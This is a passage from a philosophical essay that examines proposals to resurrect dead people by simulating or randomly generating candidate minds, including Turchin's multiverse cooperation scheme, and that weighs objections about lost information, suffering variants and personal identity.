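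That is an acceptable choice for someone to make about their own memories. But a detail can matter a great deal without leaving a trace. Suppose a woman decides on her deathbed to forgive her brother and dies before she can tell anyone. No record distinguishes her from a woman who stayed angry, yet the two would treat the brother very differently if they woke up. Her decision mattered to her at the time, and it had no effect on the world only because she died too soon to act on it.

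### Making every candidate

An agent that can't tell which candidate is right might create all of them. Sandberg suggests that for a being with unlimited computing power, simulating every possible past human might be simpler than reconstructing particular ones. Twenty missing bits would leave about a million candidates, and 300 would leave more candidates than there are atoms in the observable universe.

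If the candidate set was complete, the crowd would include the right person. But the agent would create the same crowd whichever candidate had really lived, so the guessing bound from the second section still applies. If n candidates are equally likely, the agent has a 1/n chance of identifying the right one.

In a thought experiment that Turchin quotes, Almond proposed a way to avoid building the crowd in one universe. A technician has lost the file containing someone's brain scan. He writes a program that fills an empty file with ones and zeros from a quantum random process. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, every possible sequence occurs in some branch of the universe, including the one in the lost file.

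Turchin's first objection is that the person would then exist in only a tiny share of the branches. He calls this share the person's measure, and reports that many authors regard a large enough fall in measure as equivalent to death. For a mind of 10¹⁵ bytes, he puts the chance of an exact match at 2 to the power of −10¹⁵. This treats bytes as bits. With eight bits in a byte, the exponent should be −8 × 10¹⁵, which makes an already negligible chance even smaller. *Resurrection of the dead via multiverse-wide acausal cooperation*, Turchin's earlier version of the argument, has "10^15 bites", which could mean bits or bytes.

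Turchin explains the problem with a simplified case in which a person is only a name. Bob wants to resurrect his friend John Smith but remembers only "John S". He lets a quantum generator choose each character and gets "jYY2№@11". Bob would be happy with anyone called John S-something, but John would be satisfied only with "John Smith". Turchin then improves the method with a series of patches. The table shows how the first two change John's chances.

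| How Bob generates the name | Share of copies named John Smith | Missing bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | under 10⁻³⁰ | about 100 |
| Random choice among human names | 10⁻¹⁰ | about 33 |
| Random choice between Smith and Simpson, the two names that fit Bob's memories | 1/2 | 1 |

Both patches are ordinary inference. The first uses a prior about human names and the second uses Bob's memories as evidence, but neither recovers the last bit.

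Turchin turns to other universes for that. Suppose there is a second universe exactly like Bob's except that the dead friend was called John Simpson. Each Bob tosses a quantum coin to decide whether to create Smith or Simpson. Each man then exists in half the branches of each universe, which adds up to the same measure he had before he died. Turchin concludes that if enough people in enough universes cooperate, nobody's measure has to fall. If gigabytes of information were missing, the method would take something like 10 to the power of a billion random generators.

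Bob's chance of having his own friend back is still one half, and he has no way to tell in either universe whether he does. With n equally likely candidates, the copy would match his friend in only one branch in n. The scheme avoids the guessing bound only because it no longer requires anyone to know which copy is right. The missing bit could even be whether John wanted to come back. A commenter on the earlier version objected that the same person might have agreed to resurrection in some universes and refused it in others. Turchin answered that Bob would know from John's biographical data, but the data doesn't help if John never told anyone.

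In *Restoration without Rediscovery*, Perry defends a similar method but accepts that no future technology could recover truly lost information within a single branch. Random guesswork restores a different version in each branch, so the branches together contain no more information than before. Perry still calls all the versions authentic. On his account, once every record of a difference between branches has disappeared, their observers in effect become one observer, whose past includes all the versions.

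If Perry is right, there is no single actual past for Bob to identify. But this requires that no trace of the difference between the possible pasts survives. If the laws of physics are reversible and escaping light still carries some trace of John's name, the branches remain distinct, and in each branch one of the names is wrong. Perry says the method should be a last resort for cases where rediscovery is impossible, and Bob could hardly be sure that his case was one of them.

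Random generation would also produce many damaged people. Turchin notes that an n-bit name has n variants that differ from it by one bit. A mind of 8 × 10¹⁵ bits would have about 3 × 10³¹ variants with two wrong bits. Most of these would be harmless, since changing a synapse doesn't make someone a different person. But the number of variants rises steeply with the number of errors, so however many errors someone tolerates, far more minds fall just outside that limit than within it. Turchin fears that random generation would most likely result in suffering.

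A commenter on the earlier version objected that people's traits come from the lives they have led, so a generator that set each trait at random would mostly create people who could never have existed. Their memories would be inconsistent, and they would have skills they had never practised. Turchin's last patch therefore adds the randomness to a simulated life. The AI would choose John's surname at random near the start, and the rest of his life would follow from it. Turchin says this would take only one simulated life per person.

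The commenter still doubted that such lives would occur as often in simulation as in reality. For someone who left no records, one run might be enough. For a well-documented person, a run would have to match every letter and photograph, and almost all runs would fail. If the AI steered the simulation towards the records, it would have to make each possible life exactly as likely as the evidence warranted. An unbounded agent could do this, but it would take much more than one simulation.

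### Whether a match would be the same person

Even an exact match in a distant universe would count as reconstructing the dead person only on some views of personal identity. Turchin and Chernyakov, in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, distinguish informational identity, which is the measurable similarity between two minds, from observer identity, which concerns whether an exact copy of someone would be that person. They say nobody can currently measure the second. Turchin (2018), in *Digital Immortality*, says that reconstruction could count as immortality if the AI also establishes that a copy of someone is that person.

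Cannell has no such reservation, because he thinks a person is a pattern of information. In the discussion of his essay, he argues that a randomly created file and a scan of someone's brain would be the same if they contained the same bits, since bits have "no intrinsic history tags". On this view, Almond's generator would succeed wherever it produced the right pattern, whether or not anyone there had known the person. Cannell also thinks that resemblance comes in degrees and that a partly accurate copy is better than none, so an exact match matters less to him.

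Another participant asks whether a copy with a different causal history would be the same person. The participant writes that one can believe a person survives having their brain scanned and run on a computer without believing that they survive when an unrelated process happens to produce the same pattern. Cannell replies that if an AI retraced the Earth's history, the match would not be mere coincidence. Turchin similarly tells a commenter who requires causal or biographical continuity that the surviving data link the copy to the original. This is true of everything the AI learned from the data, but the details it filled in at random have no link to the original. Someone who requires continuity could accept a copy based on rich records, though probably not one whose memories were mostly filled in at random.

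People who think identity depends on a particular living body or a soul would reject every reconstruction, however accurate.

Making several copies causes another difficulty. *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025) discusses the argument that one person can't become many, so nobody survives even a single upload. The problem is worse for approximate copies. Suppose an agent makes two reconstructions of the same woman, each with its own random tenth of connections wrong. By Sandberg's standard, both are her, but they are also two different people, because they differ from each other in about 19 per cent of their connections.

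*Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* defends branching identity, the view that a single stream of consciousness can divide. On this view, two uploads of a living person might both continue her life. The view applies less well to a dead person, because a copy made from records and random numbers doesn't branch off from anyone's stream of consciousness.

Asking the copies wouldn't settle the matter. One participant in the discussion of Cannell's essay points out that a copy remembers whatever its makers gave it. The copy who remembers forgiving her brother and the copy who remembers staying angry would both sincerely say that they were the person who had died.
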